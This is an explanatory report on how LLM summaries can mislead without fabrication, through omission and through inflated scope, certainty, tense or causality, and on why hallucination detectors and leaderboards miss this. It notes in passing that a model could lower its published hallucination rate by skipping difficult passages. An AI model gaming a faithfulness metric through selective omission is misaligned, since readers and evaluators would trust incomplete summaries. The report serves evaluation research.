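# Unfaithful Summaries Without Fabrication, and Why Hallucination Detectors Miss Them

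## Distorting a source without inventing anything

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the automatic summarization of texts. People use them to condense research papers, meeting transcripts and company filings they don't have time to read, and often act on the summary without opening the original. The best-known error in these summaries is hallucination, which usually means content with no basis in the original, such as an invented name, a made-up figure or a court case that never took place. Developers have built programs called hallucination detectors to find it.

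A summary can mislead readers even if it contains no invented content. For example, a summary of a report on a medicine might leave out a side effect or change "may help" to "helps". Every name and number in the summary would still match the report, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Whether a detector finds it depends on what changed, so each kind of change needs a name and a clear definition.

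### Faithful is not the same as true

The source is the text, transcript or record that an output is supposed to represent. An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. Most outputs that fail one of these tests also fail the other, but an output can fail either one alone.

A detail in a summary can be true and still unfaithful to the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied summaries of BBC news articles. One article was about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith winning his party's nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's own one-sentence summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the year does not appear in the article.

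A detail in a summary can also be false but faithful to the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as an example of a factual error. If a travel article makes that claim, a summary can repeat it and remain faithful to the article, but silently correcting it would be unfaithful.

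Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalize the difference by treating an answer *a* as a set of claims and comparing it with a reference *R*. Under their faithfulness criterion, *a* is hallucinated if *R* lacks sufficient evidence for any of its claims. Under their factual correctness criterion, *a* is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts or a specific claim, such as a date or name, that is false. The two criteria give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts *R*. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that *R* lacks, such as "2016" in the Goldsmith summary.

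The choice of criterion changes results. Valjakka's team had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had language models label the same answers. For most pairings of a labelling model with an answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the team told the labelling model to judge factual correctness instead of support in the reference. Their criticism is about question answering, and they note that faithfulness is often the intended target for summaries.

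Both criteria have the form "there is a claim in the answer such that…", and neither covers claims in the reference that the answer omits. A summary can therefore pass both by repeating one true sentence from a long reference and dropping everything else.

### One example, five distortions

Fabrication is content in the output that the source neither states nor implies, such as an invented name, number or event. Distortion changes what a reader would conclude from the source without fabricating anything. The border is not perfectly sharp, because a summary that turns an association into a cause makes a claim that goes beyond the source, and a strict reader could call that claim invented. In distortion, though, the people, drugs, figures and events all come from the source, and only the strength, scope or timing of a claim about them changes.

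The following source text is invented, and serves as the running example:

> In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. It may also raise the risk of falls.

Each version in the table changes only one thing in the text, and none contains a fabrication, such as placing this trial in Boston.

| Kind of distortion | Altered version | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
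|---|---|---|
| Omission: leaving out a whole fact that the reader needs | In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. | There is no sign that the drug does harm. |
| Scope inflation: stating a finding for more people, cases or conditions than the source does | In a 12-week trial of 214 adults, drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. It may also raise the risk of falls. | The result covers adults of every age. |
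| Certainty inflation: stating a claim with more confidence than the source does | In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. It also raises the risk of falls. | The danger of falls is an established fact. |
| Tense shift: changing when, or whether, something holds or happens | In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, drug A is associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. It may also raise the risk of falls. | The figure describes how patients respond today, and not what happened in one finished trial. |
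| Causal strengthening: turning a reported association into a cause | In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, drug A lowered blood pressure in 58% of patients. It may also raise the risk of falls. | The drug itself produced the improvement. |

Distortions can be favorable or unfavorable. The omission makes drug A look safer than the source does, while the certainty inflation makes it look more dangerous and might lead a patient to refuse a useful treatment. Causal strengthening is perhaps the easiest distortion to overlook, because "lowered" sounds like a shorter way of writing "was associated with lower". But blood pressure can drop over twelve weeks for reasons other than the drug. For example, people often join a trial after an unusually high reading, and their next reading tends to be closer to their average. The example doesn't rule this out.

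A change of tense can also turn a plan into an event. If the source ended with "The company plans to test drug A in younger adults" and the summary had "The company has tested drug A in younger adults", the reader would believe in a trial that nobody had run. The effect is close to fabrication, though the company, the drug and the test all come from the source.

Another kind of distortion is misleading order, where a summary puts accurate statements in a sequence that gives one of them the wrong weight or suggests a link between them that the source does not make. A two-sentence text is too short to show this.

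In practice, a summary seldom changes only one thing. "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older people" is a natural headline for the example. It combines a tense shift with causal strengthening, extends a result in 58% of 214 patients to older people in general, and omits the falls. An evaluator who records only "unfaithful" for that headline cannot tell which of the four changes led to that verdict, or whether the other three would have been missed on their own.

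### A missing fact and a missing qualifier

Two of the changes in the table are dropped qualifiers, meaning they remove a word or clause that limits a claim but keep the claim itself in the output. The scope version drops "over 60", and the certainty version drops "may". An omission, as the term is used here, removes the whole fact.

The distinction between omitting a statement and altering it determines whether most detectors can catch the problem, though the reader lacks information in either case. Most detectors test the output, or each statement in it, against the source. If the output omits the sentence about falls, there is no statement about falls to test. If it says "It also raises the risk of falls", there is a statement to test, and the test can fail because "may raise" does not entail "raises", meaning that the truth of the first does not guarantee the truth of the second.

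The result of this test depends on whether dropping a qualifier makes a claim stronger or vaguer. Removing "may" makes it stronger. Removing "over 60" from the description of the trial makes it vaguer. If 214 adults over 60 took part, then 214 adults took part. The source therefore entails the scope-inflated row of the table, but readers naturally assume that the trial included adults of all ages. The source does not entail "Drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of adults", because without any mention of the trial, the claim is about adults in general. Both wordings can leave a reader with the same false belief, but a strict entailment test has grounds to reject only the second. For a detector, a claim made vaguer by a dropped qualifier therefore resembles an omission, even though the claim is still on the page.

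*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses "omission" more broadly than this report does, for any missing decision, qualification, quantity or condition that a summary needs to preserve the source's meaning. Its dataset has 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version covers a chosen fact and the other lacks it. The missing item is the reason for a decision in 24 pairs, a qualification in 24, a quantity in 20, and a temporal, causal or comparative fact in 12. Many of these would count as dropped qualifiers here, which matters when comparing detection scores from this dataset with scores from tests that remove whole facts.

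The broader usage of "omission" has some merit. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of headlines and other news previews that mislead by leaving things out, counts misleading causality or timing and misleading scale or representativeness as forms of misleading omission. The researchers found a fairly high overlap ratio, about 0.56, between the framing of misleading headlines and that of the full context. They infer that omission rarely changes the topic and mostly shifts its perspective or implication. A missing condition can have the same effect on a reader as a missing fact. The narrower usage is justified here only because the question is what information a detector has to work with.

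### When leaving something out is fair

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an evaluator cannot count every missing fact as an error. An omission distorts the source if the missing material would have changed the reader's conclusion or decision, and is just compression otherwise.

The same omission can be fair to one reader and distort the source for another, so an evaluation has to specify whom the summary is for. In the running example, a doctor choosing a treatment would probably make the same choice if the summary said "a 12-week trial of adults over 60" and left out the figure 214, but a statistician weighing this trial against a larger one needs the number. The falls warning matters to almost anyone over 60 who is considering the drug. The trial's length matters to more readers than the figure 214 but fewer than the warning, and most to a patient who expects to take the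 drug for years.

Research on media bias has a similar standard. One definition in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) covers articles that omit important facts or constraints a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly, even if everything in the article is technically true. The needs of this "reasonable reader" determine which omissions matter, as the doctor's or the statistician's do above, but the definition has less detail about what the reader wants to do.

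*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how summarizing a text changes the decisions based on it. The texts included the management discussion sections of 300 quarterly filings by large American companies. A language model compressed each section to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Another model, acting as the investor, then assigned probabilities to three verdicts on the company (bearish, neutral or bullish), separately for the full text and the summary. The researchers averaged three runs for each text and repeated the procedure with a second investor model. They counted a decision flip when the most probable verdict differed between the full text and the summary. They also computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, to capture shifts too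 small to flip the verdict.

The investor models changed their verdicts on 7.0% of filings when they simply reread the full text, which gives a baseline for noise. After an ordinary one-pass compression by GPT-5.4-mini, they changed their verdicts on 31.5%. To find out what the compression had dropped, Lee and colleagues split the filings into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and sorted these into headline facts, context facts (caveats, offsets, comparisons) and boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the source but 9% of the compressed text. Adding the dropped context facts back to summaries that had changed a verdict restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts.

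The comparison with random facts makes this persuasive because it separates the effect of caveats from the effect of having more text. But more than 60% of the flips remained after the context was restored, and the "readers" were all models, so we don't know how often human investors would have changed their decisions. The measurement also works on whole texts, so it can show that a summary lost something that mattered to a decision, but identifying what was lost takes an extra experiment like the one with restored facts.

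### How earlier classifications divide the errors

The oldest division still in wide use comes from Maynez and colleagues, who defined a hallucination as a span of words in the summary that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. The "2016" in the Goldsmith summary is extrinsic. Another system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because Khan appears in the article, but as Goldsmith's likely rival. A third system called Goldsmith himself a "former" candidate just after his nomination. The researchers also classed this as intrinsic, though it is effectively a tense shift.

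A definition based on spans in the summary cannot cover omissions, because a missing sentence has no span. The researchers also noticed that a "summary" that only copies the document's first sentence will always pass an entailment check, since that sentence follows from the document as a whole. They recommended pairing entailment scores with a comparison against a human-written summary.

Three annotators marked hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's journalists. Counting only words that all three had marked, 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of the summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%. Of the journalists' summaries, 77% also contained a hallucination, nearly always extrinsic, because a BBC opening sentence often includes facts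 that the article below it does not repeat. These counts are dated, since the systems are older than today's chatbots and were trained on opening sentences of this kind.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have stayed in use longer than the numbers, but distortions fit them badly. Under the original wording, "drug A lowered blood pressure" is intrinsic because it misrepresents the association reported in the source. Valjakka and colleagues use a version of the split that later became common, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. An association does not contradict a cause, since the drug may well have lowered blood pressure, so under this version the same sentence is extrinsic, as an invented name is. Cossio defines intrinsic hallucination as text that directly contradicts its input but also counts the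 omission of crucial details as intrinsic, even though leaving out the falls warning contradicts nothing. Cossio also acknowledges that the field has several overlapping taxonomies and no unified framework.

A finer division came out of research on science journalism. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared statements in scientific papers with reports of the same findings in news articles and tweets. They collected 800 such pairs, 1,600 findings in all, from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, and kept only pairs whose content matched closely. Crowdworkers with a degree in the relevant field then judged four properties:

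- **Causality**: whether the finding describes a cause, a correlation, an explicit absence of any relation, or no relation at all.
- **Certainty**: how confidently it is worded, on a four-point scale.
- **Generality**: which of the two versions is broader, or whether they are equal.
- **Sensationalism**: how far the wording aims at an emotional reaction.

One of their pairs shows why the properties need separate labels. The paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy weight control. The news version said that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. It changed "fathers" to "parents", "adolescents" to "kids" and a correlation to a cause, but the word "could" made the claim less certain than the original. A single scale of exaggeration would not have recorded both kinds of change.

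The causal relation differed between paper and report in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%, counting changes that made the claim more cautious. The report was more general than the paper in 49%. A correlation, or an explicit statement that there was no relation, was reported as causation in 14.2% of the news pairs and 12.4% of the tweets. Certainty rose in about a third of both. The two outlets differed in generality, with 42.5% of news reports broader than the paper, compared with 67.4% of tweets.

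Agreement between annotators was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for both certainty and generality. Annotators agreed more on how findings ranked by certainty, with a correlation of 0.44, and the sensationalism scores showed the same correlation between one half of the judgments and the other. Annotators labelled the causality and certainty of each finding separately, and a pair counted as changed when the two labels differed, so labelling errors would produce some apparent changes even between identical claims. The researchers reduced this effect by combining three judgments and giving more weight to reliable annotators, but the 54% and 60% reported for these two properties are probably somewhat high. The generality figure is less affected because annotators saw both versions side by side.

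The writers in this study were journalists and Twitter users, so its lasting contribution to work on language models is its scheme. Three of the scheme's four properties correspond directly to causal strengthening, certainty inflation and scope inflation. The scheme does not cover tense or the omission of whole facts. The study's design could not have captured omission, because it only includes findings that have a counterpart in a report.

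Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) include omission in *HAD*'s taxonomy of 11 kinds of hallucination, which they used to generate about 90,000 training examples for a detector. Seven kinds concern faithfulness: the wrong type of task, an unmet requirement, contradiction with the input, baseless information, information omission, contradiction within the output, and incoherent structure. The other four concern factuality: errors in recalling facts, errors in combining them, fabricated entities, and false attributions to real ones.

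Information omission applies when a task "requires a complete and accurate representation" of the input. That condition suits paraphrasing or correcting grammar better than summarizing, which the researchers group separately with tasks that aim to condense. Their examples also involve small omissions. In one, the task is to correct the spelling in "The dog barked loudley at it's foe", and the output is "The dog barked loudly." In another, the output says that a girl was exhausted but leaves out "after a long day at school". Both outputs drop a phrase and keep the rest of the sentence, so neither omits a whole fact under the distinction drawn earlier. The larger of their main models correctly identified 67% of the 95 omission cases in their test set, but that result may not carry over to a warning missing from a long report.

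The remaining distortions have no clear place in the 11 categories. If the source says "may raise" and the summary says "raises", the source does not refute the summary, so this is not a contradiction with the input. Baseless information has to introduce material that the input lacks, and it is a stretch at best to say that dropping "may" does this. The category for errors in combining facts would not cover these distortions either, although its definition mentions confused time periods, omitted conditions and causes in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues judge that category against knowledge of the world, and their criteria require the output to be consistent with the input.

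| | Maynez and colleagues | Wührl and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of a whole fact | Outside the definition | No category | Information omission, if the task requires completeness |
| Scope inflation | Intrinsic, not separated | Generality | No clear category |
| Certainty inflation | Intrinsic, not separated | Certainty | No clear category |
| Tense shift | Intrinsic, not separated | No category | No clear category |
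| Causal strengthening | Intrinsic, not separated | Causality | No clear category |
| Misleading order | Outside the definition | No category | No category |
| Fabrication | Extrinsic | No category | Baseless information; fabricated entity; fictional attribution |

Newer work still has these gaps. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) merged six datasets in which people had highlighted unsupported words in model outputs, then had a language model sort the highlighted passages that a detector had missed entirely. The available labels were labelling error, overgeneralization, unsupported detail, misattribution and subjective language. Only overgeneralization suggests a claim stretched beyond its source, and there are no separate labels for certainty, time or cause. Because annotators can highlight only words that are present, such a dataset would record a summary that omitted the falls warning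 as error-free.

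## How hallucination detectors reach a verdict

A hallucination detector takes a source and a summary and returns a score, or a yes-or-no verdict, on whether the source supports the summary. Engineers have built these detectors in four main ways. The newer designs reuse parts of the older ones, and all four share a form that determines which distortions they can find.

### Four designs

The earliest detectors use natural language inference (NLI) models, which estimate the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) reports that researchers first used NLI models to check summaries in 2019 and found that training on the standard collections of text pairs transferred poorly to this task. SummaC, a tool from 2022, pairs each summary sentence with each source sentence and scores each pair as the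 probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. It keeps the best score for each summary sentence, then averages those scores. In the running example, a summary sentence about falls would score low against the source sentence about the trial and high against the one about falls, so SummaC would keep the high score. AlignScore, from 2023, replaced the NLI model with one trained on several text-comparison tasks, and it compares the summary with larger chunks of the source.

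A trained support classifier outputs one number between 0 and 1 for how well a document supports a text, instead of the three labels. Training one requires many examples of unsupported text. These were scarce, so GPT-4 wrote the ones used to train MiniCheck (2024). A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck is still the checking component in larger systems, including those in Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, and Vinod and Erk (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*.

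The best-known classifier of this kind is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3.5 million downloads of the model. The open version has only 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most of the training details confidential, but the data included RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations.

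FActScore, from 2023, introduced a different unit. A long sentence can contain several facts, some supported and some not, so FActScore has a language model split the text into atomic claims and a second model check each claim against reference material. The score is the share of claims that pass. Its developers wrote it for biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference, but the same procedure works with a single source document. A splitter might turn the running example into four claims:

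- The trial lasted 12 weeks.
- The trial included 214 adults over 60.
- Drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of the trial's patients.
- Drug A may raise the risk of falls.

In the fourth design, a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, does the whole evaluation. Developers write its instructions in ordinary language, so the details vary. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits the answer into claims, decides whether the context supports each one, and reports the share of unsupported claims as its hallucination score. The judges in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) receive a question, the evidence and an answer, and return a single word, "True" for hallucinated or "False" for supported.

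FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built, adds worked examples to the judge's prompt. These are other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinated passages, linked them to the source and labelled them. "Unwanted" means that the passage is unsupported or contradicts the article, "benign" that it is true but absent from the article, and "questionable" that the annotators were unsure. Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten annotated summaries each. The judge graded each summary after reading the annotations on the other nine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that the annotators had labelled unwanted and 27 of the 203 they considered consistent. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on flawed and sound summaries) was 84%, compared with 69% for the best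 method without such examples. Because FaithJudge needs human annotations for each article, it suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles much better than a company that summarizes new documents every day.

### The common form

Let *x* be the source and *s* the output. A detector divides *s* into claims c₁, …, cₙ, which can be sentences or atomic claims. A detector that scores the whole output at once treats *s* as a single claim. For each claim cᵢ it estimates pᵢ, the probability that *x* supports cᵢ, and then combines the estimates in one of three common ways:

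- Minimum: the score is the lowest pᵢ, and the output passes if this is at least some threshold *t*. This is the same as requiring every claim to pass.
- Mean: the score is (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n. SummaC uses this rule.
- Share supported: the score is the number of claims with pᵢ ≥ *t*, divided by n. FActScore and the judge in *HalluScan* use this rule.

Magomere and colleagues apply the all-claims rule when they evaluate single sentences. During training, they use the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n claim scores), which falls further than the ordinary mean when one claim has a low score.

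In the last step of Vinod and Erk's system, a language model weighs the scored claims and gives a verdict on the original statement. Replacing that model with a majority vote lowered F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 66.7% to 52.1% on 300 biomedical statements. Removing the split into claims had a smaller effect, lowering F1 to 60.3%.

### Deleting a claim cannot turn a pass into a fail

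If *s* passes under the all-claims rule, every pᵢ is at least *t*. Deleting one claim, cₖ, doesn't change the scores of the others, so the shorter summary also passes. The same is true of further deletions, so any selection of claims from a passing summary passes, however misleading the selection. Deleting cₖ changes the verdict only if cₖ was the only claim below *t*, in which case a fail becomes a pass.

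The proof assumes that each remaining claim keeps its score, which holds if the detector checks each claim separately against the source. A neural classifier that scores the whole summary at once could give the shorter text a lower score. But if the source entails "A and B", it also entails A, so a classifier that estimated support perfectly would never fail the shorter text after passing the longer one. A classifier that does so has made an error, although the error happens to help the reader.

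If the mean of the n scores is *m*, deleting cₖ changes it by (*m* − pₖ) / (n − 1), so the mean rises if the deleted claim scored below average and falls if it scored above. Suppose the four claims from the running example have invented scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and, for the warning about falls, 0.90. The threshold for the share supported is 0.5.

| Rule | Score with the falls warning | Score without it |
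|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Share supported | 100% | 100% |

Two of the three rules give the summary a better score when it omits the warning, and the third gives the same score. If the warning had scored 0.99, deleting it would have lowered the mean slightly, from 0.973 to 0.967, but so would deleting any other claim with that score. The formula uses the deleted claim's probability of support but not its importance, so nobody could tell from the new mean that a warning was missing.

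Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model that copies part or all of the article "would technically avoid hallucinations". They regard a summary's quality as mostly separate from its faithfulness. As a safeguard, the judge for their FaithJudge leaderboard also flags responses that fail to summarize the article in any meaningful way, and these count as hallucinated. This would probably catch a summary consisting of one trivial sentence, but not a competent summary that omits one warning, because that summary is still meaningful.

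The detector receives the whole source, including the missing fact, but no step takes a fact from the source and looks for it in the output. The term "coverage" can obscure this. Magomere and colleagues list it among the properties of a good split, but they mean that the claims together capture every checkable fact in the *output* sentence, so even perfect coverage does not help find an omission.

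LLM judges are more flexible because a developer can put any question in the prompt, including one about missing facts. The prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* has no such question. It defines a hallucinated answer as one that "contains information that is incorrect, fabricated, or not supported by the evidence", so a judge that follows the definition evaluates only what the answer contains.

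For the same reason, detectors miss any other change that leaves the output entailed by the source, such as removing "over 60" from the description of the trial in the earlier example of the 214 adults, or rearranging true statements.

### What a strict entailment test rejects

To show that a source does not entail a summary, it is enough to describe one possible situation in which the source is true and the summary is false.

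| Source | Output | A situation in which the source is true and the output false |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A may raise the risk of falls. | Drug A raises the risk of falls. | Larger trials find that the drug has no effect on falls. |
| In the trial, 58% of patients had lower blood pressure. | Patients in general have lower blood pressure on drug A. | The drug does nothing for most people outside the trial. |
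| Drug A was the standard treatment. | Drug A is the standard treatment. | A newer drug has replaced it. |
| Drug A was associated with lower blood pressure. | Drug A lowered blood pressure. | The patients also ate less salt during the trial, and this produced the whole change. |

An ideal detector would give all four outputs a low probability of support. If a real detector passes one of them, its sensitivity, the share of flawed outputs it flags, is too low. Better training data, a stronger model or a stricter prompt might fix that. None of these would help with the omitted warning, because that summary would pass even if the detector estimated every pᵢ perfectly.

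Still, these four changes are harder to detect than a plain contradiction. In each row, both sentences can be true together, so the correct NLI label is "neither". A score of entailment minus contradiction, as in SummaC, ideally gives 1 for an entailed sentence, −1 for a contradicted one and 0 for one that is neither. The verdict on these changes therefore depends on the threshold. Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI detector instead uses one minus the probability of entailment, which in principle penalizes an overstatement as heavily as a contradiction.

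### Why detectors miss changes they could catch

Training labels are one likely cause. A good summary rewords its source, so a classifier has to learn that most changes of wording are harmless. Replacing "reduced" with "cut" keeps the meaning, but replacing "may raise" with "raises" removes the uncertainty by changing little more than one short word. If the people who label the training examples mark such changes as faithful, the classifier learns to accept them. Agreement on certainty and causality was low in Wührl and colleagues' study of science reporting, which suggests that human labels on these points are unreliable. Vectara keeps most of HHEM's training details confidential, so outsiders cannot check how its training examples are labeled when a summary drops "may".

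The wording of a judge's prompt can have a similar effect. The definition in *FlashAttention with Statistics* gives four examples of a hallucinated answer, none of which is an overstatement: one that misreads the question, reverses a finding, invents a mechanism, or adds specifics that the source lacks. The prompt then defines a supported answer as "fully consistent with the evidence". "Raises" passes this test in the usual sense of "consistent", because it does not conflict with "may raise", but it fails the first half of the definition, which requires support. The judge in *HalluScan* can go wrong in another way, because its instructions allow it to use general knowledge as well as the context. If doctors already knew that drug A causes falls, that judge could accept "raises" as true even though the source has only "may raise".

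Splitting can also remove words that change a claim's meaning. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) describes how claims lose information as they get shorter, for example from "Kruger was a religious man" to "Kruger was a man". If a faithful summary says that a drug "may raise the risk of falls" and the splitter shortens this to "raises the risk of falls", the detector wrongly flags the summary. Splitting can also hide a distortion. Suppose a trial studied only people over 60 and the summary says "Drug A may raise the risk of falls at any age". If the splitter drops "at any age", the remaining claim matches the source almost word for word, and the detector misses the overstatement.

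Magomere and colleagues try to prevent such losses. Before splitting a sentence, their model lists the relations that the claims must preserve, including cause, time, comparison, negation and who said what. During training, a judge also rewards claims that keep all necessary qualifiers. Their splitter averaged about 8 claims per text, compared with about 23 for FActScore's prompt on the same model. The average F1 across supported and unsupported texts rose from 65.5% to 71.8%. However, the tests compared claims with Wikipedia passages or web search results instead of a single source. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the qualifiers contributed to the gain.

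Splitting a summary into smaller claims does not always improve detection. Lu and colleagues found that different checkers work best with claims of different sizes. One checker's confidence was highest when each claim contained two facts, although FActScore's splitter is designed to produce one fact per claim. Tamber and colleagues ran seven trained detectors on both whole summaries and split claims. Splitting raised average balanced accuracy for four detectors and lowered it for three.

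Long sources cause a separate problem, because many small models can only handle a few hundred words at a time. In June 2026, Faujdar and Kadvani measured the effect on HaluEval, a dataset whose flawed items come from asking ChatGPT for plausible but incorrect content. They tested four detectors that run on an ordinary laptop, plus a combination of two of them. Three measure how much the texts overlap in wording or meaning, and the fourth is an NLI model. The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random flawed item above a random sound one, where 0.5 is guessing. The combined detector scored 0.873 on answers to questions and 0.749 on dialogue, but all five scored between 0.469 and 0.574 on summaries.

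The NLI model had received only the first 800 characters of each document, while the median document had 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised its AUROC on summaries from 0.567 to 0.629. Doubling it again lowered the AUROC to 0.577, because most inputs were now longer than the model was configured for. The best approach followed SummaC by splitting the document into 800-character chunks, comparing each summary sentence with every chunk, keeping each sentence's highest score and averaging those scores. This reached 0.683 but required about twenty times as many model runs. Given one faithful and one unfaithful summary, the detector would still rank them in the wrong order nearly a third of the time. The flaws in this dataset are mostly small factual edits, so the results show more about how the detector handles long documents than about whether it detects a lost "may".

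Chunking removes the limit on length, but the detector can miss a qualification that appears in a different chunk from the original statement. A long report might open with "Drug A lowers blood pressure" and explain ten pages later that the effect appeared only in patients over 60. A summary that repeats the opening sentence gets a near-perfect score from the first chunk, and the later passage cannot lower it because the detector keeps only the highest score. Vinod and Erk's system has the same weakness because it cuts the document into overlapping windows of about 420 characters and gives the checker only the window most similar to each claim. A better entailment model would not solve this, since it would never receive the claim and both passages together.

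Finally, a detector's designers must decide what score counts as a failure. Vinod and Erk's system treats a claim as supported at 0.80 or above and as refuted at 0.25 or below, and it searches the web for more evidence on claims that score in between. If a claim still scores in between and the task allows only two verdicts, the system leaves it out of the final decision. An overstatement that shares nearly all its words with the source could plausibly score 0.6, which would be uncertain in this system but would pass a detector with a threshold of 0.5. Faujdar and Kadvani set each threshold on a sample of labelled examples, at the point where the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by the widest margin. This method is sensible, but it fits the threshold to the kinds of error in the sample.

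Averaging can hide a bad claim even if the detector gave it a low score. If nine claims score 0.97 and an overstatement scores 0.30, the mean is still 0.90. Taking the minimum avoids this, but then one mistakenly low score can get a faithful summary flagged, and such a score becomes more likely with every added sentence. In the chunked version of Faujdar and Kadvani's test, the minimum had a slightly higher F1 than the mean but a lower AUROC (0.633 against 0.683).

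### What a published hallucination rate measures

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, which began in 2023, is a widely used public ranking of how often language models hallucinate in summaries. For the version launched in November 2025, Vectara collected more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Vectara asks each model to summarize every article, and a commercial version of HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of a model's summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model refused to summarize.

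At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model from Google, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. A rate of 13.6% means that HHEM classified about one summary in seven as insufficiently supported by its article. A summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as a summary with ten, so the rate doesn't measure the share of a model's statements that were wrong.

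The HHEM score does not measure truth, because HHEM compares a summary only with its article. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* nevertheless describes the score as quantifying a model's tendency to produce "unsupported or false statements".

The rate also includes the detector's own errors. If *h* is the true share of summaries with a hallucination, *a* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate, the expected published rate is *ah* + *f*(1 − *h*). Suppose that 4% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination and that the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries. The published rate would be 8%, and 60% of the flagged summaries would be false alarms. This invented example shows why small differences near the top of a ranking deserve caution. Tamber and colleagues compared an earlier version of the leaderboard with a ranking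 of ten models based on human annotations. The two rankings ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently. FaithJudge's ranking differed from the human one on 6 pairs.

As the deletion argument implies, the hallucination rate does not measure omissions. Vectara's prompt tells each model to use only information in the passage, keep its tone, and never exceed 20% of its length. A model must therefore omit most of the article, and its score does not depend on whether it omitted the right parts. Because a model could improve its score by refusing to summarize difficult articles, the leaderboard also publishes an answer rate, the percentage of articles that each model summarized. But a model that summarizes every article and skips the difficult passages would keep a perfect answer rate, and its hallucination rate would probably fall. The leaderboard also lists each model's average summary length,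 which shows how much the model wrote but not whether it kept the warnings.

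## Omission and why checking the output does not reveal it

Published hallucination rates do not count omissions, but when people have counted both kinds of error, they have usually found more omissions than hallucinations. Most of these counts come from medicine, where hospitals and clinics use AI to summarize patients' records and to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. Software that turns consultations into notes is called an ambient scribe.

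### How often AI leaves out what matters

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) cites three published audits of scribe notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites a study of emergency department summaries by GPT-4 in which the gap was much smaller, with 47% of the summaries containing an omission and 42% a hallucination.

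The audit figures are shares of errors, so they don't measure how many notes had a problem. Fox's team measured that in a census of three commercial scribes run on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure of any kind. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information, though some notes described things that hadn't happened, such as a physical examination during a telephone call. The rate falls to 24.8% when invented dates and identity details are excluded, since a real patient record would have filled these in beforehand.

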